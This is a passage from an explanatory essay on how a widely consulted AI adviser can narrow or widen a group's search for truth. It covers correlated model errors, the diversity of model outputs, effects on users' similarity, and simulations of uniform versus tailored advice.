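The adviser has even more influence if its opinion doesn't change in response to its users. Suppose a user gives the AI's opinion a weight of only 10% at each consultation. The gap between the user's opinion and the AI's shrinks by a tenth each time, and after 22 consultations less than a tenth of the original gap remains. Eventually every user holds the AI's opinion, and the information they started with is lost.

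In this calculation, users never notice that they are hearing the same opinion again. This is a crude assumption, but it has some support. Zollman cites an experiment by Corazzini and colleagues in which subjects did not properly discount repeated information. An online experiment by Becker, Brackbill and Centola also provides some direct evidence on hubs. Participants estimated quantities such as the calories in food, and group estimates improved in decentralized networks but got worse in centralized ones, according to Northwestern University's *How does network structure influence the wisdom of crowds?* The hubs were ordinary participants with no special knowledge.

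Hubs can also do damage by spreading true results. In *Learning from Neighbors*, Bala and Goyal (1993) work through an example with a "royal family" of five. Everyone on the endless line starts slightly in favour of B, the better option, and tries it once in the first round. If all five in the royal family fail, everyone has seen five failures and at most three successes, even though infinitely many people have just succeeded with B. In this example, that is enough to make the whole population switch to A. If B succeeds 55% of the time, the chance of this is 0.45⁵, or about 1.8%. An AI that cites the same few famous trials to every clinician could give those trials the same influence as the royal family.

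Bala and Goyal also found that, even with a royal family, the population is certain to learn the truth if its starting beliefs vary so widely that, for each possibility, some people are arbitrarily close to sure of it. These people keep trying an option after everyone else has given it up, and their neighbours see the results.

### Private advice and the marble game

An adviser can start an information cascade before anyone has spoken. In the marble game, each person's draw is right two times in three, which makes the odds 2 to 1 in favour of the colour drawn. Suppose everyone first asks an AI that is right 80% of the time. Its answer makes the odds 4 to 1 in favour of the colour it names, which outweighs any single draw, so all three hundred people announce the AI's colour whatever they have drawn. Their majority is therefore right only as often as the AI, 80% of the time, however many people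 take part.

In the ordinary game, players can hear who spoke before them, so they can work out that the later announcements carry no new information. Zollman reports that experimental subjects still give those announcements too much weight. With private advice, listeners do not know which announcements came from the AI. A clinician who hears ten colleagues recommend A may count ten independent opinions when all ten colleagues are repeating the AI's advice.

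Zollman mentions that a group will escape a cascade and eventually reach the right answer if some people may receive private evidence strong enough to outweigh everything they have heard from others. A clinician could get such evidence from the results of a large trial, but not from seeing ten patients.

Cascades and overly influential individuals existed before AI, so AI advising should be compared with imperfect human groups. *Network structure and naive sequential learning* (2020) studies people who act in turn and take each predecessor's action at face value. If nearly all of them observe more than one other person, someone must have disproportionate influence, and the group normally learns imperfectly.

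### When a hub deserves its influence

A widely consulted adviser helps when its influence matches its reliability, because the best way to combine independent estimates that are right on average is to weight each by its precision (one divided by its average squared error).

Take 100 people whose errors are independent and have a variance of 1. Their simple average has a variance of 0.01. Now add the adviser from the star network, whose influence was about a third, and suppose its own error variance is 0.25. It is as good as the average of four people, so it deserves a weight of 4/104, or under 4%. With a weight of one third, the group's final estimate has a variance of

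$$\left(\frac{1}{3}\right)^2\times 0.25+\left(\frac{2}{3}\right)^2\times\frac{1}{100}\approx 0.032$$

which is three times as large as it would be without the adviser. The adviser does no harm if its error variance is 0.05 or less, meaning that it is at least as accurate as the average of twenty independent people. At 0.02, as accurate as the average of fifty, it deserves exactly the third that it has.

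### How many opinions there really are

Shared advice also makes people's errors resemble one another, and a short formula gives the cost. Suppose n people have errors with the same variance, σ², and the correlation between any two people's errors is r. The variance of their average is the sum of n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, divided by n²:

$$\frac{n\sigma^2+n(n-1)r\sigma^2}{n^2}=\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\bigl(1+(n-1)r\bigr)$$

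If the errors were independent, m people would have an average with variance σ²/m. Setting the two expressions equal gives the number of independent people whose average would be just as accurate:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

As n grows, this effective number approaches but never exceeds 1/r. In an example from *Odds Law* (2026), a thousand voters whose errors have a correlation of 0.1 count for about ten independent ones. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) credits the idea to Kish (1965).

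Take the 100 independent people again, with a group variance of 0.01. This time each consults a shared AI, which reduces each person's error variance from 1 to 0.25 but gives their errors a correlation of 0.2. The variance of the group's average is now

$$\frac{0.25}{100}\times(1+99\times 0.2)=0.052$$

Every individual is far more accurate than before, but the group's average has five times the variance. The 100 people are now equivalent to fewer than five independent people. The correlation between their errors would have to stay below about 0.03 for the group's average to be no less accurate than before.

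Whether advice helps a group depends on the group's size. With these variances, it helps a group of n people only if r is below 3/(n − 1). A correlation of 0.2 is therefore harmless in groups of fewer than sixteen, where individual accuracy matters more. For three hundred clinicians the limit is 0.01, so the same adviser could improve the judgement of a hospital team and worsen that of a profession.

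But people are rarely independent to begin with, and this changes the picture a good deal. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between the errors of human forecasters. If the 100 people start with a correlation of 0.1, their average has a variance of 0.109 before they take any advice. The advised group, at 0.052, is then twice as good, and the correlation could rise to about 0.43 before the advice did harm. If they start at 0.3, the group's variance is about 0.31, so it would do better even if all 100 people repeated the AI's answer word for word, with a variance of 0.25. The alarming version of the example needs a crowd that is close to independent, and few real crowds are. (Asking several AIs may not restore much independence either: the errors of the three models that Spiro tested had an average correlation of 0.77, which makes three models worth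 about 1.2.)

Majority votes work a little differently from averages. *Odds Law* proves that correlation alone does not stop a large group from voting correctly. It only slows the gain in accuracy as the group grows, unless the shared influence can push the typical member's accuracy below one half. This can happen easily. Suppose clinicians who judge for themselves are right 60% of the time, and the AI is wrong on some question. If more than one in six clinicians follow the AI, fewer than half of the whole group will be right, and a larger group will make a wrong majority more likely. If clinicians are right 80% of the time on their own, more than three in eight would have to follow the AI for this to happen.

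*Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) analyses the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament. Forecasters on the same team could see each other's forecasts, and pairs of teammates were wrong together 1.15 times as often as pairs from different teams. Forecasters with the same training shared no more errors than those with different training. Team membership may not have been random, so the team result is only an association. Still, the findings suggest that an AI that teaches people how to think about a question might preserve more independence than one that tells them the answer.

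*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) offers related evidence from pooled AI forecasts. A statistical procedure that learned how much weight to give each model favoured models whose errors were independent of the rest. A model's individual accuracy had almost no effect on its weight.

### The case for agreeing with the adviser

Independent errors help a group only because they can cancel out. People who all use the same correct table of logarithms have no errors to cancel, so they lose nothing by agreeing. If an adviser's error is smaller than that of the crowd's average, everybody who repeats the adviser's answer is better off, and so is the group. The 100 forecasters with a correlation of 0.1 have a group variance of 0.109, and adding more people cannot bring it below 0.1. An adviser with an error variance of 0.05 is more accurate than this crowd at any size.

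The case is stronger still where people can check the answers. By 2026, AI systems were settling open problems in mathematics with proofs written in formal languages such as Lean, in which a computer program verifies every step. If a million people accept a theorem because the same AI proved it, their beliefs are completely correlated, but the proof does not depend on how many people believe it, and one person can run the check for everybody. A shared adviser can also make corrections spread faster, since a developer who fixes an error in one model fixes it for all the model's users, without having to correct each person separately.

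Unlike a proof, a choice between two treatments can be checked only by treating patients, and the advice affects which treatment they get. An AI may also be right 95% of the time on medical questions that trials have already answered, but do little better than chance on a treatment that hardly anyone has tried, because the evidence does not exist yet. Clinicians who trust it equally on both will give its advice about the new treatment far more weight than it deserves. Using a team of differing AI agents as the adviser, as Singer and Garzino Demo propose, could reduce errors. But if the team still gives every clinician the same recommendation, nobody will collect the results that would expose its mistakes.

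## How alike AI answers are, and how alike they make their users

In the calculations so far, people who share an adviser were assumed to become more alike, and only the degree varied. Researchers have measured this, but "alike" can mean at least four things. AI answers, or the people who use them, can share a style (the same words and phrases), claims (the facts they state), methods and topics (such as the same proof or research question), or beliefs about the right answer, including wrong ones.

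Each kind of sameness can occur without the others. Two clinicians may get answers in almost identical prose, but one answer recommends the old treatment and the other the new. Or one clinician may read about side effects and the other about cost, yet both conclude the old treatment is better. Similar prose doesn't harm the clinicians' search for the better treatment, but that search can end if they both choose the same one.

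In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tested whether models that give similar answers also make the same mistakes. They collected 50 answers from each of 38 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts, and measured how close in meaning each pair of models' answers were. They then gave the models ten sets of questions with definite answers and counted how often both models in a pair gave the same wrong answer. On a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is the maximum, the score for shared errors was 0.141 among the pairs closest in meaning and 0.139 among the pairs furthest apart. Similarity in meaning therefore did not predict shared errors, but all the models were fairly close in meaning, which left little room for a relationship to show. A second measure, which uses a compression program to detect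 patterns that two models' raw text has in common, predicted shared errors better. The score fell from 0.167 among the pairs with the most patterns in common to 0.086 among those with the fewest.

### How many different facts the models state

The most detailed measurement of claims is in *Epistemic Diversity and Knowledge Collapse in Large Language Models* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2025), which examines how many different facts people would meet if many of them asked about the same topic, each in their own way. The team put 155 topics to 27 models released between 2023 and 2025. The topics ranged from nuclear weapons to K-pop and included public figures and events from 12 countries. For each topic, every model answered 200 differently worded prompts adapted from real conversations with ChatGPT.

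A language model then split the 1.7 million responses into about 70 million single claims, and a program grouped claims together only if each implied the other. Similar wording would have been a poor test, because "Claude Shannon is the father of information theory" and the same sentence with "not" in it score 0.94 out of 1 on a common measure of similarity. In a check of claims the program had left ungrouped, about 14% belonged with others, so every source looks somewhat more varied than it is.

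To turn the groups into a single number, the team borrowed a measure that ecologists use for the variety of species. If a share $p_i$ of all the claims about a topic falls into group $i$, the diversity is

$$D=\exp\Bigl(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Bigr)$$

Four equally common claims give a diversity of 4. If one of the four makes up 70% of what a model states and the others 10% each, the diversity is about 2.6. A figure of 1,000 therefore means a source is as varied as one that states 1,000 different claims equally often. Larger samples contain more rare claims, so the team trimmed the samples until each covered about the same share of its source's claims.

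For comparison, they put the text of the top Google results for each topic through the same process. The averages per topic were as follows, with the figures for twenty pages and for the average models taken from the study's regression:

| Source | Diversity of claims |
|---|---|
| Average model, from memory | 940 |
| Average model, given web passages to draw on | 1,596 |
| Top 20 search results | 2,333 |
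| GPT-5, the most diverse model | 2,621 |
| Top 40 search results | 3,110 |

*AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026), a University of Copenhagen press release, puts GPT-5 at least 18.7% below Google in diversity, and the paper gives nearly the same figure. The data support a smaller gap. The forty Google pages scored 3,110, which is 18.7% more than GPT-5's 2,621, so GPT-5 was 15.7% less diverse than the pages. However, the search figures are probably too low, because the pages covered too little of the web's claims for the team to trim the samples in the same way.

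Newer models did better in three of the four families, and GPT-5 and Google's Gemma 3 improved sharply. Alibaba's Qwen models hardly changed. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so if the trend continued, later models may now match the forty pages.

Larger models gave less varied answers. Medium-sized models averaged a diversity score of about 910, while small ones scored 219 higher and large ones 186 lower. Wright and colleagues suspect that large models memorize more and so repeat the likeliest claims more often. This is evidence against assuming that more capable advisers give more varied answers.

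Giving the models web passages raised diversity by about 70% on average. The gain was largest for general topics and for a few countries, including the United States, and small for others. The team ran its searches from the US, and countries with more varied search results gained more. For five of eight countries, the models' claims also matched the English Wikipedia better than the local-language edition, and the reverse was true for none. A group that relies on these models would first lose knowledge that nobody has written down in English.

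### How many search results does a person read?

The study compares what the two sources contain rather than what a reader takes from them, since hardly anyone reads forty web pages or sends a chatbot 200 prompts about one topic. The median page in the study had about 2,100 tokens, or some 1,600 words, so forty pages come to more than 60,000 words and would take over four hours to read. With twenty pages, GPT-5 comes out ahead of search, at least on the study's conservative figures. Someone who opens three results will see far fewer claims than either page count suggests.

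For a group, what matters is how much its members' information overlaps. The 200 prompts can stand for 200 people who each ask once. The forty pages could be the reading of one person who reads them all, or of many people who each open a few. If those people all start at the top of the same list, search concentrates attention too. But the study searched only for the name of the topic, and real searchers type different words, so a real group would bring up many more pages. It is hard to tell which of these matters more without observing what people read. The closest evidence that Wright and colleagues cite is a 2025 study by Melumad and Yun, in which people who relied on language models developed a shallower and less original understanding than people who used ordinary search.

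The measure also doesn't account for whether claims are true, so a model that invented facts would score higher, and a good textbook might score low. The result therefore matters for collective inquiry only when the missing claim is one the group needs, such as an early report that the new treatment worked at one hospital.

### The same example and the same proof

Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026) avoid this problem in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* by counting only valid answers from ten models. Mathematicians have at least 200 proofs that there are infinitely many primes, but when models were asked ten times for a proof, they gave Euclid's every time. When asked 100 times to write about a famous physicist, models named about 6% of the people on Wikipedia's list, most often Einstein. All the models together covered between 2% and 24% of the corresponding lists, depending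 on the profession.

Most of this narrowness is in a model's default answers. In ten separate conversations with the same prompt, models averaged between 1.9 and 4 different valid names. When the researchers instead kept asking for somebody else within one conversation, the typical model produced 83 more names across the whole set of prompts, and it produced 51 more when they asked for several at once. Pushing further can also produce invalid names, which made up 71% of those from one older model, Qwen 2.5. A user can therefore get variety fairly easily by asking for more, but a million users who each ask once and accept the reply will mostly get the same few answers.

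Euclid's proof is correct, so it gives nobody a false belief. But people who see only that proof don't learn the techniques that other proofs would have taught them, and a later problem may need one. Clinicians who all think of the same test to run have a similar problem. Kirsten and colleagues accept that one standard answer is often what a user needs. Different models also favoured different names and proofs, so a profession that used several models would get somewhat more variety.

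A narrower range of answers can also be an improvement. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* (Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran, 2025) compared the range of models' output with that of their training data. Efficient code was more common in the output than in the training data, which benefits everybody. But the models also wrote only positive reviews of books that had divided readers, and somebody who reads such a review gets a false idea of what other readers thought.

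Models from different companies also tend to give similar answers. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 26,000 real user queries that were each open to many reasonable answers. They found that different models' responses were often close in meaning. As Tieman and Markou's result shows, this does not establish whether the models are wrong on the same questions.

### Does a second model catch the first one's mistakes?

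A clinician who doubts one AI's answer can ask another company's AI, but this helps less if the two make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if each had picked a wrong option at random. In a larger set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies.

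Newer models follow the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pick the better response in each of 400 pairs where the correct choice was known. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, so the three together provide about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges.

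This has a large effect on how far a user should trust agreement. Suppose two models are each wrong 8% of the time. If their errors were independent, they would both be wrong on 0.64% of questions, and an answer on which they agreed would be wrong less than 1% of the time. With a correlation of 0.56, they are both wrong on

$$0.08^2+0.56\times 0.08\times 0.92\approx 4.8\%$$

of questions. The second model then repeats about 60% of the first one's mistakes, and an answer on which they agree is wrong about 5% of the time. The second opinion has reduced the risk from 8% to 5%, when the user might have expected it almost to vanish.

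A higher correlation can still come with fewer errors. Hossain and colleagues also tested five older, smaller models, which were right 66% of the time and had an error correlation of 0.20. By the same formula, two of these models would both be wrong on about 16% of questions. A profession that moved from the weaker models to the stronger ones would have fewer independent opinions but also far fewer shared mistakes.

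*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 competition mathematics problems, and every model was wrong on 17 of them (5.2%). A statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted only 2.3%. If the answer key is wrong for some of the 17, the true share is smaller. In a separate pool of 15 models, errors were only modestly more correlated between models from the same company (0.53) than between models from different companies (0.46).

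*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that were wrong on questions about Colombian law chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

Asking the same model again is even less useful. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports that, when small models make numerical estimates, the error correlation is 0.91 between two answers from the same model and 0.59 between answers from different models. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed hard science questions that people had asked GPT-4.1 fifty times each. The model gave the same answer at least 80% of the time on about three-quarters of the questions, and that answer was wrong for 48% of those questions.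 Newer models get more of these questions right, but it is a mistake to treat any model's repeated answer as confirmation.

*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found one clear exception to the general pattern. It scored how far models' responses deviated from what 62 tasks called for. Eight models deviated in much the same places, with an average correlation of 0.90, but for Claude and Gemini the correlation was only 0.12. Whether asking a second model helps may therefore depend a good deal on the two models and the question.

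Part of the correlation must come from the questions, because human experts also fail on the same hard ones. Hossain and colleagues adjusted for difficulty, as measured by the weaker models' errors, and the correlation among the strong models barely changed on their main set of questions. But clinicians need a comparison with the colleagues they would otherwise have asked, and these studies mostly compare models with chance or with one another. The human correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 that Spiro cites come from different questions and different people.

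Shared judgements can also matter where it is hard to tell who is right. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each employer interviews the quarter of applicants that its AI ranks highest. If twenty employers ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen AI model, about 20% got none. Twenty perfectly accurate employers would also reject the same unsuitable people, so the 20% measures how similar the models' rankings are, and only part of it can be due to error.

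### From similar answers to similar users

Similar AI answers need not make users alike, because people may ignore an answer, rewrite it, or take only what suits them. *Generative AI Enhances Individual Creativity but Reduces the Collective Diversity of Novel Content* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) reports a well-known early experiment in which 293 people each wrote an eight-sentence story. Some worked unaided, some could ask GPT-4 for one starting idea, and some could ask for up to five. Readers rated stories from the five-idea group as 8.1% more novel than the unaided ones. But the AI-assisted stories also resembled one another more than the unaided stories did, by 10.7% in the one-idea group.

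There are still few experiments of this kind. De Rooij and Biskjaer's 2026 meta-analysis of AI and similarity in creative output reportedly covers 19 studies and 61 effects. *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), an earlier and broader meta-analysis by Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, pooled 28 studies. People working with AI did somewhat better than people working alone (by 0.27 standard deviations), but their ideas were 0.86 standard deviations less diverse, a large effect by the usual conventions.

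Padmakumar and He's *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (2024) complicates this. People wrote argumentative essays alone, with GPT-3, or with InstructGPT, a version that OpenAI had trained further on human feedback. GPT-3 did not make the essays significantly more alike. InstructGPT did, but the added similarity came from the model's text. The passages people wrote themselves were as varied as the essays written alone, so there was no sign that the writers had become more alike. Stories and essays also have no correct answer, so these experiments can measure similarity but not whether a group would get a factual question wrong.

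Science is closer to the clinicians' case. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 41.3 million natural science papers. Scientists who used AI in their research published 3.02 times as many papers as those who did not and received 4.84 times as many citations. But AI-assisted research covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics and involved 22% less engagement between scientists, measured by how often papers that built on the same earlier work cited one another.

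These are associations, and scientists who take up AI may already have been more productive. "AI" here also covers several decades of machine learning, most of which does not involve asking a chatbot for advice. The most likely explanation for the narrowing is that AI methods draw people towards problems with plenty of data. This would affect the search for true answers in the same way as the clinicians' neglect of the new treatment. But the effect is modest, and a 4.63% narrower range need not outweigh a threefold rise in output. Simulations of science can trace how such narrowing would affect discovery, but Hao and colleagues did not measure whether the narrower research was less accurate.

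### Whether beliefs converge

The clearest experiments on beliefs use an AI that researchers have deliberately biased. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant biased toward one answer or the other, and a control group had none. People with an assistant were about twice as likely to write a passage that agreed with it. In a survey afterwards, their stated opinions had also moved in its direction. So if assistants had the same bias across many private conversations, they could push a population's views in that direction. The experiment does not show how biased ordinary assistants are, how long the change lasts, or whether people's views would move as readily on a factual question they knew something about.

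Spiro looked for such a shift in forecasts, which can be scored against what happened. He used 179 yes-or-no questions on the forecasting site Metaculus that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. If forecasters were absorbing the AI's errors, the crowd's forecasts should have moved towards the AI's. They did, with a correlation of 0.20, but they were also moving towards the truth as news came in. After allowing for this, Spiro detected no influence from AI.

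This null result is weak evidence that people resist an AI's errors. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated. It compared forecasts from before November 2022 with the first ones after February 1, 2023, when ChatGPT was about two months old. It also measured the AI's "pull" with later models, which no forecaster could have consulted. And Metaculus forecasters had good reason not to defer to an AI, because their average squared error was 0.084, about half that of the best of the three models.

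Spiro also compared the kinds of question that people and models got wrong. Before ChatGPT's release, the Metaculus crowd overestimated the chance of technological events by 25 percentage points on average, and the models overestimated it too. Across five subject areas, the crowd's errors and the models' errors had a correlation of 0.87. The correlation was −0.28 for questions that closed after the release, but there were only 60 of these, so the change could be due to chance. Spiro attributes the early match to the models learning people's biases from their writing. The calculation of when a hub deserves its influence assumed that the adviser's error was independent of its users' errors. If Spiro is right, an adviser trained on its users' writing would often be wrong where they already were, so it would have to be more accurate than that calculation requires.

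## When tailored recommendations widen a group's search

An adviser that gives everyone the same answer can narrow a group's search. If it considered each user's circumstances, it might give people different answers and keep the search wide. Tailoring here means fitting advice to the user's problem, not their opinions.

The bandit model can't test this idea because its better treatment is the same for every clinician. Tailoring matters when the best choice depends on what else a person has already chosen. Sina Fazelpour, Joseph O'Brien and Hannah Rubin simulated such problems on an NK landscape in *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* and compared uniform, randomized and tailored advice.

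### Decisions that depend on one another

An NK landscape represents a problem as N yes-or-no decisions. A complete set of answers is a strategy, and each strategy has a value called its fitness. *Human search in a fitness landscape* (2019) traces the idea from population genetics to a model of how proteins evolve, and credits Levinthal with bringing that model into social science to study firms whose activities depend on one another.

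Write a strategy as $d=(d_1,\dots,d_N)$, where each $d_i$ is 0 or 1. Its fitness is the average contribution of its decisions:

$$f(d)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\phi_i\bigl(d_i;\,S(d_i)\bigr)$$

Here $S(d_i)$ stands for the K other decisions that affect decision i, and $\phi_i$ is a table with a number between 0 and 1 for every combination of their answers. The computer fills in the tables at random for each run, then rescales the results so that the best strategy is worth 1.

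If K is 0, each decision has a better answer regardless of the others. With 20 decisions there are more than a million strategies, but 20 separate comparisons are enough to find the best one. When K is larger, changing one answer also alters what other decisions contribute. A search that makes one change at a time can then get stuck on a local peak, a strategy that no single change improves even though better ones exist. In the extreme case, where every decision depends on all 19 others, a strategy's value is independent of the values of the 20 strategies one change away. Each strategy then has a 1 in 21 chance of being better than all 20, so about 50,000 strategies are local peaks.

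An example with two decisions shows why this matters for advice. Suppose research teams are developing a drug for a neglected tropical disease. Each team sets its screening software to look for either the most potent compound (1) or one that survives heat (0). It also decides whether patients will get the drug at hospitals with refrigerators (1) or from village health workers without refrigerators (0). The leading team has chosen (1,1) and a trailing team has chosen (0,0).

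| Compound, delivery | Value if the decisions interact | Value if they are independent |
|---|---|---|
| (0,0), the trailing team | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| (1,0) | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| (0,1) | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| (1,1), the leading team | 1.0 | 1.0 |

If the decisions interact and the trailing team copies only the leader's choice of compound, it will have a potent drug that spoils in the heat, worth 0.3. The compound is a good choice only with refrigerators, so the team rejects the change and loses the time it spent considering it.

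If the decisions are independent, perhaps because neither compound needs refrigeration, copying the leader's compound raises the trailing team's value from 0.7 to 0.9, whatever delivery method the leader uses. In both cases, copying the leader's whole strategy would bring the team straight to 1.0, but an AI that can advise only on the compound can't recommend that.

### The simulated research community

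In the simulation, 100 research teams each face 20 decisions and start with random strategies. A random network determines which teams can see each other's strategies. Each team has the expertise to change only some decisions by itself: 5, 10 or 15 of the 20, depending on the run. In every round, a team does one of three things:

1. **Copy.** With a chance of 10% (20% in some runs), the team looks at its most successful neighbour and takes over that neighbour's whole strategy if it is better.
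2. **Ask the AI.** In a set share of the remaining rounds, the team asks the AI and follows the advice if it raises the value of its strategy. The researchers varied this share, the use rate, from 12.5% to 87.5%.
3. **Explore.** Otherwise the team reverses one randomly chosen decision within its expertise, and keeps the change if it helps.

Copying or using the AI takes up a team's round even if it yields nothing. With a 10% chance of copying, a team explores in about two-thirds of rounds when the AI use rate is 25%, but in only 11% when it is 87.5%.

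The AI can advise on the ten of the 20 decisions that Fazelpour and his co-authors call computational. In drug research, these might include how to analyse data or predict a compound's chemical properties. The other ten might concern animal studies or whether patients will keep taking the drug.

Modularity is the degree to which a team can solve the two halves separately. For each decision, let $k_{in}$ be the number of decisions in its own half that affect its contribution, counting the decision itself, and let $k_{out}$ be the number in the other half. The modularity of a half is then

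$$\rho=\frac{\sum k_{in}}{\sum k_{in}+\sum k_{out}}$$

with both sums running over the decisions in that half. In the main runs K is 9, so ten decisions affect each contribution. A modularity of 1 means all ten are in the same half, while at 0.8 two of the ten are in the other half on average, and at 0.6 four are. If compound and delivery were the two halves of the drug problem, their modularity would be 0.5 when they interact and 1 when they are independent.

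The researchers measured success by the average value of the teams' strategies. In nearly every run, all 100 teams settled on the same strategy before the end. The researchers measured transient diversity, the useful variety that precedes agreement, by adding up over the rounds the average number of decisions on which two teams differed. They ran each combination of settings 1,000 times and compared the results with those of identical communities without AI.

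### The same advice for everyone

The uniform AI gives the computational half of the most successful team's strategy to every team that asks. It ignores the other ten decisions made by the leading team and the asking team.

This advice cut transient diversity by 25% on average, but it improved the final result when modularity was 0.8 or more, especially at low to moderate use. At 0.7 or below, it made little difference at best, and at high use rates it left the community worse off than with no AI.

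Uniform advice does harm in two ways, one of which is premature consensus. Many teams copy the same computational half early on, when the leader has found a good solution but not the best one, and the alternatives disappear before anyone has developed them. This happens even when the advice fits, and it explains why, on highly modular problems, the benefit shrank as use rose.

The other is wasted rounds. When the halves interact, the leader's choices often don't fit the asker's situation, as with the drug that needed a refrigerator. The asker rejects them, but has used up a round it could have spent exploring. A team that explores less finds fewer improvements, so its neighbours have less to copy.

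However, diversity fell most on the highly modular problems, where uniform advice helped. If a computational half works equally well with any animal study or delivery method, teams lose nothing of value by switching from a worse study or method to a better one. On the less modular problems, diversity fell less, but results stagnated or got worse. Diversity alone would therefore be a misleading measure of whether the advice helped.

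The effect of uniform advice also depended on the teams' own expertise. Over the first tenth of the rounds, it produced large gains both for narrow teams, which could change 5 decisions by themselves, and for broad teams, which could change 15. By the end, the narrow teams had kept a small benefit, but the broad teams' gains had often turned into losses. Narrow teams leave many possibilities untried, and the AI fills some of these gaps. Broad teams would have tried most possibilities anyway, so they have more to lose from agreeing early. A profession that judged an AI tool by its first few months could therefore reach the wrong conclusion, particularly if its members were already good at their work.

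### Choosing at random among the best

One simple remedy is to stop recommending a single best answer. In the randomized design, each time somebody asks, the AI picks one of the ten most successful teams at random and recommends that team's computational half. The idea comes from Jain, Creel and Wilson's proposal to use randomization when machine learning systems allocate scarce resources.

Randomization helped only when the problem was highly modular. When the problem's halves were fully separable, it preserved the benefits of uniform advice even at high use rates and did slightly better than advice tailored to each team. Several computational halves can work well on such problems, and choosing among them at random keeps more of them in use for longer.

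On less modular problems, randomized advice did about as badly as uniform advice. It changes which recommendation a team gets, but the recommendations still don't suit the team. If all ten leading teams deliver their drugs through hospitals, a team without refrigerators gains nothing from hearing about a different leader's compound each time. Randomized advice also reduced diversity under all the conditions tested. So variety in an adviser's answers, which many studies of AI output measure, is not enough to keep a group's search wide.

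### Advice fitted to the team's situation

The tailored AI takes a team's whole strategy into account, including the ten decisions it can't advise on. It calculates what would happen if the team reversed each of the ten computational decisions in turn, and recommends the change that would help most. For the team without refrigerators, switching to the potent compound lowers the value from 0.7 to 0.3, so the tailored AI wouldn't suggest it.

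This design helped substantially on the less modular problems, where uniform advice had been useless or harmful, and it helped across a wide range of use rates. At low use rates, it also kept transient diversity at or slightly above the level of a community without AI. Two teams that use the same compound but deliver it differently can get different advice, and so continue in different directions.

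Tailored and uniform advice differ in more than how well they fit the asker. The uniform AI replaces ten decisions at once with another team's, while the tailored AI changes one decision and can suggest something nobody has tried. To find out which difference mattered, Fazelpour and colleagues added a design that copies a whole computational half from another team, as the uniform AI does, but chooses the half that would work best with the asker's other decisions. This design also did much better than the uniform AI. Since the two differ only in how they choose which team to copy, the improvement must come from fitting the advice to the asker.

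Tailored advice helped least when the halves were fully separable. At a modularity of 1, each computational decision depends on the other nine, and about one in 11 of the 1,024 possible computational halves is a local peak. An AI that always recommends the best next step leads a team to a nearby peak and then has nothing more to suggest. Copying a successful team's whole half can move a team off such a peak in one step, which may be why randomized advice did slightly better here.

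When the halves are separable, time spent with the AI also contributes nothing to the ten decisions it can't advise on. A better computational choice helps a team's search among those decisions only when the halves interact, because it can then change which animal study or delivery method works best.

The researchers tested both explanations. An AI that could recommend the best pair of changes did better than one limited to single changes, and at some settings its benefit grew with modularity instead of shrinking. They also gave teams more expertise in one half of the problem than in the other. Tailored advice helped much more when about three-quarters of a team's expertise was outside the computational half than when about three-quarters was inside it, and the difference was greatest on fully separable problems. How much a tailored adviser helps therefore depends partly on whether people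 use their own time for the work it can't do.

A separate simulation without any AI adviser also supports the idea that fit matters. Almirall and Tucci (2026), in *Improving Today, Narrowing Tomorrow*, simulated 100 firms on landscapes of 48 decisions for 400 rounds. Some firms copied part of the best neighbour's strategy. Others compared up to ten practices from a shared catalogue of those common among leading firms, and adopted whichever worked best with their own other decisions.

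In the second half of the simulation, the share of firms with a strategy of their own fell by 14 percentage points under copying and by 6 with the catalogue. The best strategy found by any firm was about equally good under both methods at round 200, but by round 400 it was better with the catalogue. The methods differ both in where ideas come from and in how firms judge them, so the comparison can't show how much of the advantage is due to judging fit.

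Almirall and Tucci also made firms adopt the most common practice in the catalogue, whether or not it suited them. The best strategy found got worse, but the firms became less alike, with the average pair differing on 22.6 of 48 decisions, compared with 18.1 under free choice. The imposed practice disrupted each firm's other arrangements differently, and each firm made different repairs. Advice that doesn't fit can therefore harm a group without making its members more alike, and a study that measured only similarity would miss the damage.

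Judging which practice fits helps little when the practices are much alike. When firms started out nearly identical, being able to compare ten practices instead of one raised the best value found by 0.0004. In the most diverse populations the gain was 0.0091, about twenty times as large. Both gains are small next to the typical firm's value of nearly 0.7. An adviser that learns what works from its users' practices would face the same limit, because it can match people with suitable methods only while people still use different ones.

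### How often to ask

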